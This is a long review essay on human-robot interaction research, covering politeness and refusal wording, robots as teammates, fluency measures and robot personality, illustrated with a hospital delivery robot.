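Another linguist, Robin Lakoff, proposed a simpler basis in 1973. Speakers should be clear and be polite, and being polite means following three rules: don't impose, give options, and make the other person feel good. Bar-Or, Regev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Sociolinguistics-Based Framework for the Study of Politeness in Human-Computer Interaction*, prefer Lakoff's rules for machines and raise four objections to face:

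- Face may be too strong a notion for people's dealings with a computer.
- The strategies for saving face rely on words, but a machine can also be rude in what it does, for instance by restarting for an update while someone is working.
- People in different cultures may understand face differently.
- The theory is complex, so designers may find it hard to turn into rules.

Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024), in *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, reply that face may well be too strong a notion for websites and computer applications, but that it suits robots better, especially social ones. One reason to agree is that other people can usually hear what a robot says. A website can reject a password without anyone else knowing, but if a robot tells a porter on a busy ward that he has loaded it badly, he may be embarrassed in front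 of his colleagues, even if none of them thinks the robot has opinions.

The objection would be stronger against the idea that a robot has its own face to save, but the theory doesn't need that idea when the speaker is a robot. For example, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) treat robots as having no face needs in *Tact in Noncompliance* and consider only threats to the person's face.

Bar-Or and colleagues' case is stronger for a robot's words than for its actions. A robot that parks across a doorway imposes on everyone without speaking. This clearly threatens negative face, but Brown and Levinson's strategies are mostly ways of phrasing things. Lakoff's rules apply to the parking as well, but they can conflict. A robot that stops to greet every busy nurse is being friendly but also imposing on them, and the rules do not settle which matters more. Brown and Levinson's formula at least requires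 the designer to consider who the nurse is and how much the interruption would disrupt her work.

Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction*, used Lakoff's politeness rules to design a robotic arm that set a table. In polite mode, it introduced itself on a screen, asked when to start and whether the meal was meat or dairy, and afterwards offered to change the plates. In the other mode, it only set out the dairy utensils and displayed "finish". Thirty students rated their satisfaction with the polite mode at 4.2 out of 5 and with the other at 2.2, and they trusted the polite mode more. Among 20 older adults, the differences were smaller and not significant, and only half of them noticed that the modes differed. The students may have preferred the polite mode more for the choice of plates than for its courteous wording, although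 offering a choice is also polite under Lakoff's rules.

### What people expect from a polite robot

In *Should robots be polite?*, Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) interviewed 17 German speakers about politeness between people. They then showed them a Furhat robot, a talking head with an animated face, and asked what its manners would be like.

Participants described two kinds of politeness in humans. Adaptive politeness adjusts to the listener, through attention, hints and even white lies. Rule-governed politeness follows conventions, such as saying "please" and using the formal word for "you". Participants expected mostly rule-governed politeness from the robot. Because it had no feelings, it could not be annoyed or have a bad day, so one participant expected it to be polite "at a constant level". Sixteen of the 17 participants mentioned that other parties, such as programmers and companies,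 controlled how it behaved. One wondered whether only humans could be polite, meaning the programmers but not the robot.

If these expectations are a good guide, much of Brown and Levinson's formula is unnecessary for robots. The hospital robot would not have to work out how well it knew the porter or how senior the surgeon was, because the same civil sentence would suit both. However, people's expectations may change once they talk to a robot. Fifteen participants then had a short conversation with Furhat. Eleven of them said clearly afterwards whether their expectations had changed, and five of those eleven said they had.

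### Asking for help

Experiments on requests give more support to warmth. *Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) compared ways for a robot to ask people for help. Positive politeness was the most effective, according to Kaptelinin and colleagues. This suggests that the hospital robot stuck at a door would do better to say "Could you give me a hand? We'll get Ward 4 its lunch on time" than to apologise formally for the intrusion.

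Kaptelinin and colleagues also cite studies in which people were more willing to give a polite robot priority at a lift or let it through a crowd. These small favours take only a few seconds. Politeness brought no advantage in studies where a robot encouraged people to keep going with a boring or physically hard task. It may be enough to persuade people who are already nearly willing, but not to make a dull task seem worthwhile.

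### Giving advice

Advice can threaten positive face because it implies that the listener does not know what to do. Torrey, Fussell and Kiesler (2013), in *How a robot should give advice*, tested two ways of softening it: hedges, such as "maybe", "probably" and "I think", and discourse markers, such as "well", "so" and "you know", which add little meaning but make speech less formal.

*Teaching robots linguistic hedges and discourse markers* (Steele, 2014) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of novices making cupcakes while a helper gave instructions, then rated how considerate, controlling and likeable the helper was. In some videos the helper was human; in others, the researchers had superimposed a robot on the same footage. Hedges and discourse markers each improved people's impressions of the helper, but using both was no better than using one. Robots that softened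 their advice were rated more favorably than humans who did. The researchers suggest that informal speech from a robot surprised viewers, which would have made their reaction stronger.

If surprise explains the robots' advantage over humans, that advantage may not last now that people regularly hear machines chat informally. The robots in the videos also kept the human actors' voices, which may have made the informality sound more natural than a synthetic voice would have. In 2015, *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive* confirmed the benefit of polite advice in a broader sample and found that people's responses depended more on their gender than on their age.

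Hedging can make it harder to tell when a robot is really in doubt, a problem the ratings would not measure. Susan Fussell points out that people hedge "even when they know exactly", and listeners usually allow for this. But a nurse needs to know when a robot is unsure. If it says "I think these tablets are for bed six" every time, she cannot tell whether it is being polite or warning her, and she may start to ignore the phrase. Since discourse markers worked without hedges, the robot could say "So, these tablets are for bed six" when it has read the label clearly, and keep "I think" for when it has not.

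Polite advice can be direct. In a 2017 study by Lee and colleagues, patients were generally more likely to follow a healthcare robot's advice when the robot combined direct speech with polite gestures.

### Answering rudeness with rudeness

Nurses on the cancer wards in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study swore at their delivery robot. Few people would blame a person for swearing back, and Kaptelinin and colleagues tested whether people would be as understanding of a robot. Each of 24 students at a Swedish university sat at a café table with a researcher posing as another customer, while a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator waited on them. The researcher and the robot each followed a polite or a rude script, and every student saw all four combinations. For instance, when the customer demanded fast service, the rude robot replied that there were a lot of customers and asked, "are you blind?"

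The students rated each scene from 1 to 5:

| Robot | Customer | The robot's behaviour was justifiable | The student felt comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | Polite | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Polite | Rude | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Rude | Rude | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Rude | Polite | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Students found the robot's rudeness much easier to justify when the customer had been rude first. Several disliked it when the robot stayed polite to a rude customer, and one found it weird for a robot to ignore rudeness and be too friendly. But they were least comfortable when both the robot and the customer were rude. On a hospital ward, a robot that answered back might seem justified but still make things worse for the patient in the next bed.

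The students also judged the robot in front of them more kindly than robots in general. Ten described its rudeness to a rude customer as understandable, but when asked whether robots should be rude to rude people, 17 of the 24 were at least partly against it, mainly because a robot has no feelings to hurt and so no right to act offended. All of the students were taking a master's course in human-robot interaction and had programmed Pepper before, so they knew better than most people that the robot had no feelings.

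None of the four robots was simply firm. The hospital robot could be firm without insulting the person or pretending that nothing has happened, for example by saying "Please stop kicking me. I am carrying medicines". Kaptelinin and colleagues suggest adding neutral behaviour to future experiments. This comparison seems more useful to designers, who are unlikely to want a robot that insults people.

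### Matching a refusal to the request

A robot sometimes has to refuse a request because it would be wrong to comply. Moral norms determine which requests it should refuse, but the robot also has to decide how to word the refusal. A moral refusal threatens the requester's positive face, because it expresses disapproval of what they want. Wording that is too harsh may humiliate someone over something minor, while wording that is too gentle may suggest that the request was acceptable.

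Jackson and colleagues proposed that a robot's reply should threaten face in proportion to the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people in the United States videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!").

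Viewers thought the rebuke much too harsh for the hint, and there was weak evidence that they thought the question too soft for the wallet. A Bayes factor measures how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 1 favours neither, and researchers often treat anything below 3 as inconclusive. The factor was nearly 89,000 for the rebuke being too harsh and 2.7 for the question being too soft.

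The robot became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked someone for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of gentleness. The experiment also gives some reassurance that gentleness is safe, because viewers thought it equally wrong for the robot to search the wallet whichever reply they heard. That matters because likeability alone would be a weak reason for gentleness when the robot's more important job is to guard a wallet.

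Viewers rated the robot as both too polite and too direct before they saw any refusal. Directness is therefore not simply the opposite of politeness, and a robot may be able to refuse plainly without being rude.

### Direct and formal refusals

*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) tested all four of Brown and Levinson's spoken strategies. In the study's story, Sam and Riley are building a circuit with a robot that keeps the time and hands out the codes they need to get paid. While Sam is in the toilet, Riley makes requests of the robot. Each of 31 people from an engineering university played Riley and made four kinds of request to a Furhat robot. The researchers ranked these from most to least serious: hand over Sam's pay code, take five minutes off the pair's recorded time, agree that Sam was unqualified, and, as a joke, pretend not to recognise Sam. The robot had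 one reply for each strategy, and every participant heard each reply to each kind of request.

In 2026, Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with 200 people, who were mostly from North America and watched videos of the exchanges. Participants in both experiments rated the replies from 1 to 7:

| Strategy | The robot's reply | Appropriate, 2024 | Appropriate, 2026 | Effective, 2024 | Effective, 2026 |
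|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Positive politeness | It calls Riley "friend" and asks, "aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Negative politeness | It apologises and says that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Off record | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.6 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

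In both experiments, people rated the two direct replies as more effective than the two indirect ones. They rated the formal apology as the most appropriate reply overall and the most polite, although in Brown and Levinson's theory a hint should be more polite. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which the robot is harsher about worse requests but always direct. It would use the blunt reply for requests that could cost someone money, such as stealing a pay code, and the formal apology for unkind requests.

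There is a stronger case for robots to refuse directly than to vary how harshly they refuse. In the 2024 experiment, the best reply depended somewhat on the request. In the larger experiment, the researchers found evidence that a reply's effectiveness did not depend on what Riley had asked for, but the result for appropriateness was inconclusive. The formal refusal was about as effective as the blunt one and a little more appropriate, so a designer could reasonably use it every time. The main argument for bluntness is that people thought the formal reply was milder than the requests deserved. They still preferred it, perhaps because they do not think a robot should rebuke people as harshly as they deserve.

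It is less clear that friendliness is a mistake in a refusal. Each strategy had only one scripted reply, and the friendly one was sarcastic. The hint contained no refusal, and one participant in 2026 complained that the robot never gave a yes or no. Neither experiment included a reply that was both friendly and clear, such as "I can't do that, Riley, but I'm happy to help you both with step five." The poor ratings for friendly refusals therefore don't conflict with Srinivasan and Takayama's finding that friendly requests work well.

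A robot could also soften a refusal by saying it is unable to comply. If a visitor asks the hospital robot for another patient's test results, "I don't have access to those" avoids criticizing the visitor, but it implies that the robot would hand them over if it could. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving the moral reason as well, or instead, so "I'm sorry, those results are private" would be better.

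### The power behind a polite refusal

The 2026 experiment by Mott, Smith and colleagues also asked participants what else they would want to know if they were judging the robot in a real workplace. Only five commented on its choice of words. Far more asked how it worked or how it decided what was inappropriate, and many were worried about its power:

- About 20 wanted to know what data it collected or who would see them. One asked whether it would report bad behaviour to anyone or tell Sam about it afterwards.
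- Seventeen were concerned that it could enforce its designers' norms on the people it worked with.
- Sixteen asked whether the organisation had given it authority over the workers.
- About 15 raised the values and possible biases of the people who made it.

Participants raised power and surveillance without being prompted by the question. Their concerns also affect how Brown and Levinson's formula applies. A nurse has considerable power over a robot that only carries trays, so it should speak to her with some deference. But if the robot sends a record of her requests to her manager, the manager has power over her through the robot, and a humble "I am sorry" misleads her about what is at stake. The robot should tell her about the record, preferably before she asks it for anything.

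Mott, Smith and colleagues argue that designers should put such concerns ahead of finding the most appropriate wording, and should consider whether a robot ought to respond to bad behaviour at all. A robot can object to an unkind remark about Sam only if it is listening to what people say about Sam. A hospital might therefore have its robot refuse to falsify a delivery time, which the robot has to record anyway, but not have it monitor how the nurses talk about one another.

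## Robots as teammates

A hospital robot could phrase every request perfectly and still be hard to work with if it always brought the linen while the nurses were handing over to the night shift. Working well with people also takes good timing and some idea of what they are about to do. Researchers who try to give robots these abilities often describe their aim as turning the robot from a tool into a teammate.

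### What makes a team

Team members share a goal, depend on one another to reach it and adjust to what the others do. When a nurse and a porter slide a patient from a bed onto a trolley, both want the patient on the trolley, neither can move the patient alone, and if the porter's grip slips, the nurse stops pulling.

A tool does not adjust to its user in this way, though the user adjusts to it, as when a nurse learns where to hook the straps of a hoist. People who merely work side by side may adjust to each other a little, but they don't depend on each other. A window cleaner on the ward steps aside for the nurse, but either could finish the day's work if the other went home.

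The hospital robot is somewhere in between. The nurses need it to bring the trays and it needs them to unload it, so they are interdependent. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, treats interdependence as central to making robots less like tools and more like teammates. But if the robot keeps to its timetable whatever is happening on the ward, only the nurses adjust. It also shares their goal only in the sense that someone programmed it to produce the result they want.

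### Joint action and shared mental models

In joint action, people coordinate their movements and timing to bring something about together. This goes more smoothly when they have a shared mental model, meaning similar ideas about who should do what and when. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, cite research on human teams in which members with similar mental models performed better than members whose models were more accurate but less alike. For example, two nurses who both expect to change the sheets before giving out medicines will work well together even if the opposite order is slightly faster, but they will get in each other's way if only one of them knows the faster order. A robot with the best possible plan can therefore be a bad partner for someone who expects a different one.

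*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) sets out what a machine would need to work as a teammate. The requirements are based on what people need to coordinate with each other: an agreement to work together, predictability, directability and common ground.

The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is usually tacit. It commits people to put the joint work ahead of their own short-term goals and to give notice before they drop out. Drivers, for example, tacitly agree to follow the rules of the road, and a driver who has to break them to rush someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others. A robot delivering lunch to a hospital ward should likewise tell the nurses that its battery is failing before it stops.

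Predictability means that partners can tell what the machine will do next. Airline pilots have sometimes been unable to work out what a highly automated flight system was doing or why. Klein and colleagues point out that the more a machine adapts to its users, the harder it may be to predict, and the less willing those users may be to adapt to it.

Directability means that people can change what the robot is doing when priorities change. One method is a policy, a limit that people can set or lift without rewriting the software. A charge nurse could use one to keep the robot out of the corridor during the evening handover.

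Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, explain that people can predict each other only because they have it. Maintaining it takes work. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander call a member of his staff to check that he or she had noticed a critical event on a large shared display, because the display couldn't show him who had seen it. Similarly, a robot that posts "Lift 2 is blocked" on a ward screen can't tell from the post alone who has read it.

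The hardest part of teamwork for a robot may be knowing when to speak up. An automated flight system can compensate for ice on a wing without telling the crew, until it nears the limit of what it can do and they suddenly have to take over. Alarms with fixed thresholds tend to go off too early or too late. Constant messages are no better, because each one takes up someone's time, and Klein and colleagues expect all team members to keep such demands low. A robot delivering medicines should report a worn wheel before it breaks down on the way, but it doesn't need to tell the nurses about every bump.

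### Anticipating a partner's next step

People who repeat a task together begin to prepare for each other's next move. Hoffman and Breazeal (2007), in *Cost-Based Anticipatory Action Selection for Human–Robot Fluency*, built a simulated robot that did the same. In a virtual factory, a person brought cart parts to a workbench, and the robot fetched the tool that joined them, such as a welder for the body or a wrench for a wheel. A reactive version waited to see the parts before fetching a tool. An anticipatory version learned which tool the person's next step usually required, and fetched it early if the likely benefit outweighed the likely loss from a wrong guess.

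To take invented numbers, suppose that fetching the welder early saves 20 seconds if the person does bring the body and wastes 30 seconds if not. If p is the probability that the person brings it, the robot should go early when

20p > 30(1 − p)

or when p is above 0.6. In the researchers' own calculations, a robot whose partner always brought the body should start fetching the welder early on the fifth trial. If the partner brought it only 70 per cent of the time, the robot should keep waiting for 12 trials.

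The researchers then asked people to build ten carts with one version of the robot or the other. Among the 27 people whose times they could analyse, best times were significantly faster with the anticipatory robot, but average times were not. People's ratings of the two versions differed much more. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the anticipatory robot's contribution to fluency at 5.7 and the reactive robot's at 4.1. For commitment to the team's success, the ratings were 5.0 and 2.8. One person said the reactive robot "seemed more like an assembly tool than a team member".

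The anticipatory robot minimised the expected time, and people took its good timing as a sign of commitment, although neither robot was committed to anything. A designer who wants a robot that will keep working on a task when things go wrong has to test for that separately.

The robot's anticipation also made some people harder for it to predict. They noticed that it was changing its behaviour and began to bring the parts in a different order to find out how it worked. This is close to the irony that Klein and colleagues described. Several participants said the team would have done better if they had known beforehand that the robot was learning from them, so a short explanation might have helped.

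### Signals and handovers

The person also has to anticipate the robot. Suppose two cups stand side by side and the robot reaches for the left one. The most direct paths to the two cups look much the same at first. If the robot swings its arm out to the left from the start, the movement is less efficient but more legible, meaning that an observer can tell its goal early. When a person and a robot prepared tea orders together in an experiment, legible movements led to more fluent teamwork than movements that simply matched what the person expected.

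More conspicuous signals are not always better. In an experiment on fetching and delivering objects, people noticed a flashing light on the robot, but it did not make the work more fluent by objective measures. It also lowered their ratings of the collaboration and their awareness of what was going on around them.

Handing over an object requires good signals within a second or two. The giver holds out a cup, the receiver grips it, and the giver lets go after feeling the receiver take the weight. A robot must time its release so that it neither drops the cup nor makes the person tug at it. People exchange some of these signals through the object, as they do when carrying a sofa together. In a 2025 experiment on physical collaboration, participants found working with another person significantly more fluent than working with a robot, and motion sensors recorded differences in how the pairs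 moved. The researchers suggested building robots that can send and receive humanlike signals through touch.

### Swapping roles

In cross-training, people on a team swap jobs so that each learns what the other needs. Nikolaidis and Shah tried this with 36 people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place every screw before any drilling began, while others wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. The researchers gave the robot a starting plan that clashed with its partner's preference, so that it had something to learn.

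The robot's model of the task had two parts. One was a set of probabilities for what the person would do next. The other was a set of rewards, which determined what the robot itself would do. Training took place in a virtual environment and went through two phases:

1. The person placed screws and the robot drilled. The robot updated its probabilities by counting what the person did in each situation.
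2. They swapped jobs. The robot raised the reward for each drilling action the person chose, and so learned how the person wanted its own job done.

Participants repeated both phases, and the robot worked out a new plan each time. A comparison group never swapped roles, but always placed the screws and graded each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with the physical robot.

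| Measure | Swapped roles | Graded the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the robot's drilling actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Agreement that "Abbie is trustworthy", from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Time both were moving | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Time the person waited | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Time the robot waited | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |

Cross-training also left the robot less uncertain about the person's next move. The researchers measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero if the person always does the same thing in a given situation and highest if every option is equally likely. Among the 28 people whose preference did not change, entropy fell further in the cross-training group.

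The three times in the table come from only 20 of the 36 people, those who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. The paper reports a 41 per cent decrease in the person's waiting time, but a fall from 10.2 to 7.2 seconds is 29 per cent. The comparison group waited 41 per cent longer than the cross-training group. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a later account of the method, also reports better team performance and more trust. The additional trust seems warranted, because the robot's plan matched people's preferences better.

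It is less clear that the swap itself made the difference. The robot may simply have had better information, because a person who does the robot's job shows it exactly what to do, whereas from a bad grade it learns only that it did the wrong thing. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group who demonstrated the drilling but did not practise with the robot in both roles.

### Measuring fluency

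The times in the table measure fluency, which Guy Hoffman defines as the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team" (quoted in *MAD-TN*, 2019). Hoffman uses four measures: the time the person is idle, the time the robot is idle, the time both are active at once (concurrent activity), and the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's (functional delay). *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) expresses each as a percentage of the total task time. *MAD-TN* adds the time when both are idle.

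Suppose the hospital robot has an arm and passes boxes to a nurse, who puts them in a cupboard. The job takes 60 seconds. The nurse is active for 45 seconds and the robot for 40, including 25 seconds when both are active. At least one of them is active for 45 + 40 − 25 = 60 seconds, so they are never idle at the same time. The last column below gives the results for a slower robot.

| Measure | Original robot | Slower robot |
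|---|---|---|
| Nurse idle | 15 s (25%) | 15 s (25%) |
| Robot idle | 20 s (33%) | 0 s (0%) |
| Both active | 25 s (42%) | 45 s (75%) |
| Both idle | 0 s (0%) | 0 s (0%) |

Functional delay is not in the table because it depends on the order of the actions, which cannot be worked out from the totals. If the robot starts to take away an empty box three seconds after the nurse puts it down, the delay is three seconds, even though she is already filling the shelf. Four such delays would come to 12 seconds, or 20 per cent of the task. If the robot started before she had put the box down, the delay would be negative.

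The slower robot stretches its movements to fill the time it used to spend waiting, but passes each box at the same moment as before. Researchers usually treat low idle time and high concurrent activity as signs of fluency, so the slower robot scores much better. Yet the nurse has shelved no more boxes and has waited just as long. Robot speed may also have affected the results in a real experiment. In *Grip-that-there* (2021), concurrent activity was mostly higher in a task that needed more coordination than in one that needed less. The researchers suggest this may be because the robot took longer over each action than the person did.

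The measures also correspond only loosely to people's impressions of fluency. *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions* (Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 study in which Hoffman showed people videos of a simulated team. Viewers' impressions were related to the person's idle time and to functional delay, but not to the other two measures. Oddly, viewers thought the team was more fluent when the person was idle for longer, perhaps because they saw waiting as a chance to rest.

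Weiss and colleagues repeated the test with videos of a real person and robot, and showed each set to about 50 people. Most ratings did not change with the timing. The clearest exception was that viewers rated the teamwork as more fluent when both partners were active for 49 per cent of the time than when both were active for 28 per cent. The researchers could have missed other effects because some of the videos were rather similar. For example, the person was idle for between 73 and 86 per cent of the time in all three videos that tested human idle time. Viewers also did not have to wait for the robot themselves.

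A team can do the wrong thing fluently, so even a perfect measure of fluency would not measure good teamwork. If the robot quickly passed the wrong medicines and the nurse shelved them without reading the labels, they would score very well. If she stopped to read a label, or the robot stopped to ask which shelf she meant, the score would probably fall. A hospital should also count how many boxes end up on the right shelf, and see what the robot does when an emergency takes the nurse away halfway through.

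### Robots that admit mistakes

A robot can also affect how the people on a team treat one another. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 153 people played a game in 51 groups of three people and a Nao robot. Every player built a stretch of railway on a tablet, and if one failed, the whole group failed the round. The researchers rigged the game so that each player, including the robot, failed twice in 30 rounds.

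In some groups, the robot made a "vulnerable" comment after each round, such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." In others, it made a neutral comment, such as how many rounds the group had completed, or said nothing. Participants with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds during the game, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of this was conversation between the people. Those with the vulnerable robot also described their groups as more positive and more fun, though not more supportive.

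People shared the conversation more evenly when the robot spoke, whether its remarks were vulnerable or neutral. The researchers rated each person's share of the group's talking from 0, for exactly a third, to 1, for all of it. The average was 0.14 with both the vulnerable and the neutral robot, and 0.25 with the silent one. The neutral robot only recited the score, which seems to have been enough to make the conversation more even.

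The conversation may have doubled for reasons other than the robot's admissions of error. The vulnerable robot also told jokes and personal stories, including one about its undefeated soccer team. It had only two mistakes of its own to admit, so most of its 30 comments must have been something else. Perhaps people talked more because the robot was funny, or because its jokes were bad. A fairer test would compare a robot that admits its mistakes with one that makes the same jokes but doesn't admit them.

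More conversation does not necessarily improve teamwork. Most participants barely knew the others in their group, so a robot that got them talking was probably useful. Nurses who have worked together for years may not need that help, especially during a medicine round. Designers should still consider how a robot affects the conversation around it. *Robots in Groups and Teams*, a 2020 review by Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, found that even small changes in a robot's nonverbal behaviour and personality can affect how a group behaves.

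### The dispute over the word "teammate"

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that researchers had been too quick to assume robots could succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. For example, the Basic Compact requires team members to put aside their own short-term goals for the team, which a robot without a self can't do because it has no goals of its own.

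The experiments answer part of this. Cross-training gave a robot a model of its partner's preferences that was good enough for drilling three screws, and people who worked with the anticipatory robot did not reject it. But both tasks were narrow and repetitive. A ward team also has to agree on what to do when two patients need help at once, and a model of who places which screw doesn't help with that. Neither robot acquired a self, so if a teammate must have one, better engineering of this kind will not produce it.

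In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2022 book, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises a different objection, that computers are very unlike people. For example, they are not legally or morally responsible participants. He prefers the term "tele-bots", for devices that people control. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* (2022) also objects that the word "teammate" encourages designers to copy human abilities when they could use what computers do better. A hospital robot can notify twelve wards of a delay at once, which no porter can do, but a designer imitating a porter might not think of adding this ability.

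The same article reports warnings from Lionel Robert, whose experiments on trust repair came up earlier. He says people who treat humanlike robots as teammates may misuse them out of emotional attachment, expect them to take responsibility, and form false beliefs about what the robots are suitable for.

Some researchers think that the choice between calling a robot a "tool" and calling it a "teammate" matters little in practice. Bruni et al., who build such machines, call the debate "quite sterile" because it ignores the conditions in which people use them, and suggest thinking of the machine as a sidekick. The term avoids implying that the robot is a person's equal, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the robot's mistakes.

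Others think robots could be teammates of a limited kind. Klein and colleagues wrote that no automation then existing or expected could fully enter into the agreements people make with each other, but that machines might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be. People work with children and novices but also supervise them. Calling robots teammates may also have practical benefits. In an experiment with 54 teams, people who identified with their robots trusted them more, and teams that trusted their robots more performed better. This gives hospitals a reason to encourage nurses to see a robot as one of the team, provided the robot deserves their trust.

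The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "teammate". According to HFES's *Book Review*, Shneiderman argues against machines that behave as much like a cooperating human as possible. The team player that Klein and colleagues describe need not resemble a human, but it must be directable, meaning that people keep control of it. A hospital robot can therefore anticipate what nurses need, signal its next action and change its route when they tell it to, without being designed to act like a human colleague.

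Shneiderman's point about responsibility still holds for such a robot. Ward staff need to know who is responsible for it, and calling it a teammate makes it easier to forget to appoint someone.

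## Robot personality

*Robots with Attitudes* (Becker, Ahrens et al., 2025) defines personality as a set of traits that appear as consistent patterns of behaviour, which lets others predict what someone will do. Nurses, for example, can work around a porter who is always ten minutes late because they know what he is like. Designers who give robots personalities hope that people will come to know a robot in the same way. A robot can have a personality in this sense without any inner life, as long as people read its stable behaviour as traits.

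Researchers usually describe the traits with the five-factor model, also called the Big Five:

- **Extraversion**: being outgoing and talkative. Its opposite is introversion.
- **Agreeableness**: being kind and cooperative.
- **Conscientiousness**: being organised and self-controlled.
- **Neuroticism**: being easily upset. Its opposite is emotional stability.
- **Openness**: being curious and receptive to new ideas.

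Personality lasts longer than emotion, so a robot with a calm personality can still sound alarmed when a patient falls. Personality also differs from a role, which is what the job requires. Any robot porter has to announce its deliveries, whether it does so shyly or boisterously. Personality is also separate from politeness, since shy and boisterous people can both respect someone's face, or public self-image.

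Personality traits are hard to keep apart in practice. Becker and colleagues tried to make one version of a robot less agreeable, and it made snarky comments and hid its face in its hands when it got something wrong. Many would simply call this robot rude, and people did rate it as less agreeable, but they also rated it as much less emotionally stable.

A robot's role can also hide its personality. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, had a language model talk as a chat partner, a shop assistant or a customer, with or without an instruction to show one of the five traits. A second model then rated its personality. The role explained 42 per cent of the variation in the openness ratings, while the instruction to be open explained only 25 per cent. Neuroticism was noticeable in every role when the model was told to show it,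 but shop assistants without that instruction all sounded rather alike. If human listeners judge as the second model did, a linen robot told to be curious and imaginative may sound much like any other linen robot.

### Making a robot seem outgoing or shy

Suppose the hospital robot has a head and an arm, and has to tell a ward that lunch will be late. A designer could have it give the message in two ways:

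| Cue | Extravert | Introvert |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Hi, everyone! Lift 2 is blocked, but I'll be there with your lunch at 12.40!" | "Lift 2 is blocked. Lunch will arrive at 12.40." |
| Voice | Fast and loud, with a lively pitch | Slower, quieter and more even |
| Gesture | A wide wave | A small nod |
| Gaze | It looks round at the whole group | It looks briefly at the nurse in charge |

Both versions give the nurses the same facts, and neither is impolite.

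A robot can seem to have a personality without a face or a voice. *Toward a Universal Concept of Artificial Personality* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could tell different personalities apart in a robot arm even when it did not speak. Speech made a clear difference only when the arm was meant to seem very extraverted or disagreeable.

Designers used to script a robot's every line and movement, but now they can describe its personality to a language model, which generates the words. In *M2HRI*, Hasan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave each robot a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. Software turned the scores into phrases such as "extremely outgoing" and added them to the model's instructions, leaving out any trait with a neutral score of 3. *Exploring Robot Personality Traits and Their Influence on User Affect and Experience* (Zhang, Kovacs and colleagues, 2025) gives examples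 of what such robots might say about working in a restaurant. The extraverted robot is "super grateful for the amazing people I meet every day!", while the neurotic one is "um, grateful for the support I get from my colleagues here".

### Similar or complementary personalities

Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about which personalities people prefer. According to the similarity-attraction hypothesis, people like those who resemble them, so an introverted nurse should prefer an introverted robot. According to the complementarity hypothesis, she should prefer an extraverted one, perhaps because it would do more of the talking.

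Early experiments found evidence both that people prefer robots with personalities like their own and that they prefer robots with opposite ones. In *Can Robots Manifest Personality?* (2006), Lee and colleagues had 48 people interact with an extraverted or introverted version of the robot dog Aibo. People recognised its personality correctly. They enjoyed the dog more, and thought it more intelligent and socially attractive, when its personality was the opposite of their own. Two years later, Tapus and Matarić tested a robot that coaches people through exercises after a stroke, and found that participants preferred a robot with a personality similar to theirs. The robot's style ranged from challenging, for extraverts, to nurturing, for introverts.

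Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. The robot dog was for play, while the coach had to get people through a dull exercise. The coach's styles also differed in more than extraversion, so an introvert who liked the nurturing coach may have wanted gentleness rather than an introverted robot. Lee's experiment also had only about twelve people for each pairing of human and robot personality.

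*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) reviewed both experiments, among others. It combined 13 studies, with 980 participants, and found a correlation of 0.24 between how closely a robot's personality matched a person's and how readily that person accepted the robot. The advantage of similarity is modest. If a robot matches someone better than average, the chance that they will accept it more than average is roughly 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if matching made no difference. Results varied between studies by much more than chance would explain, so the average may not apply to a particular robot.

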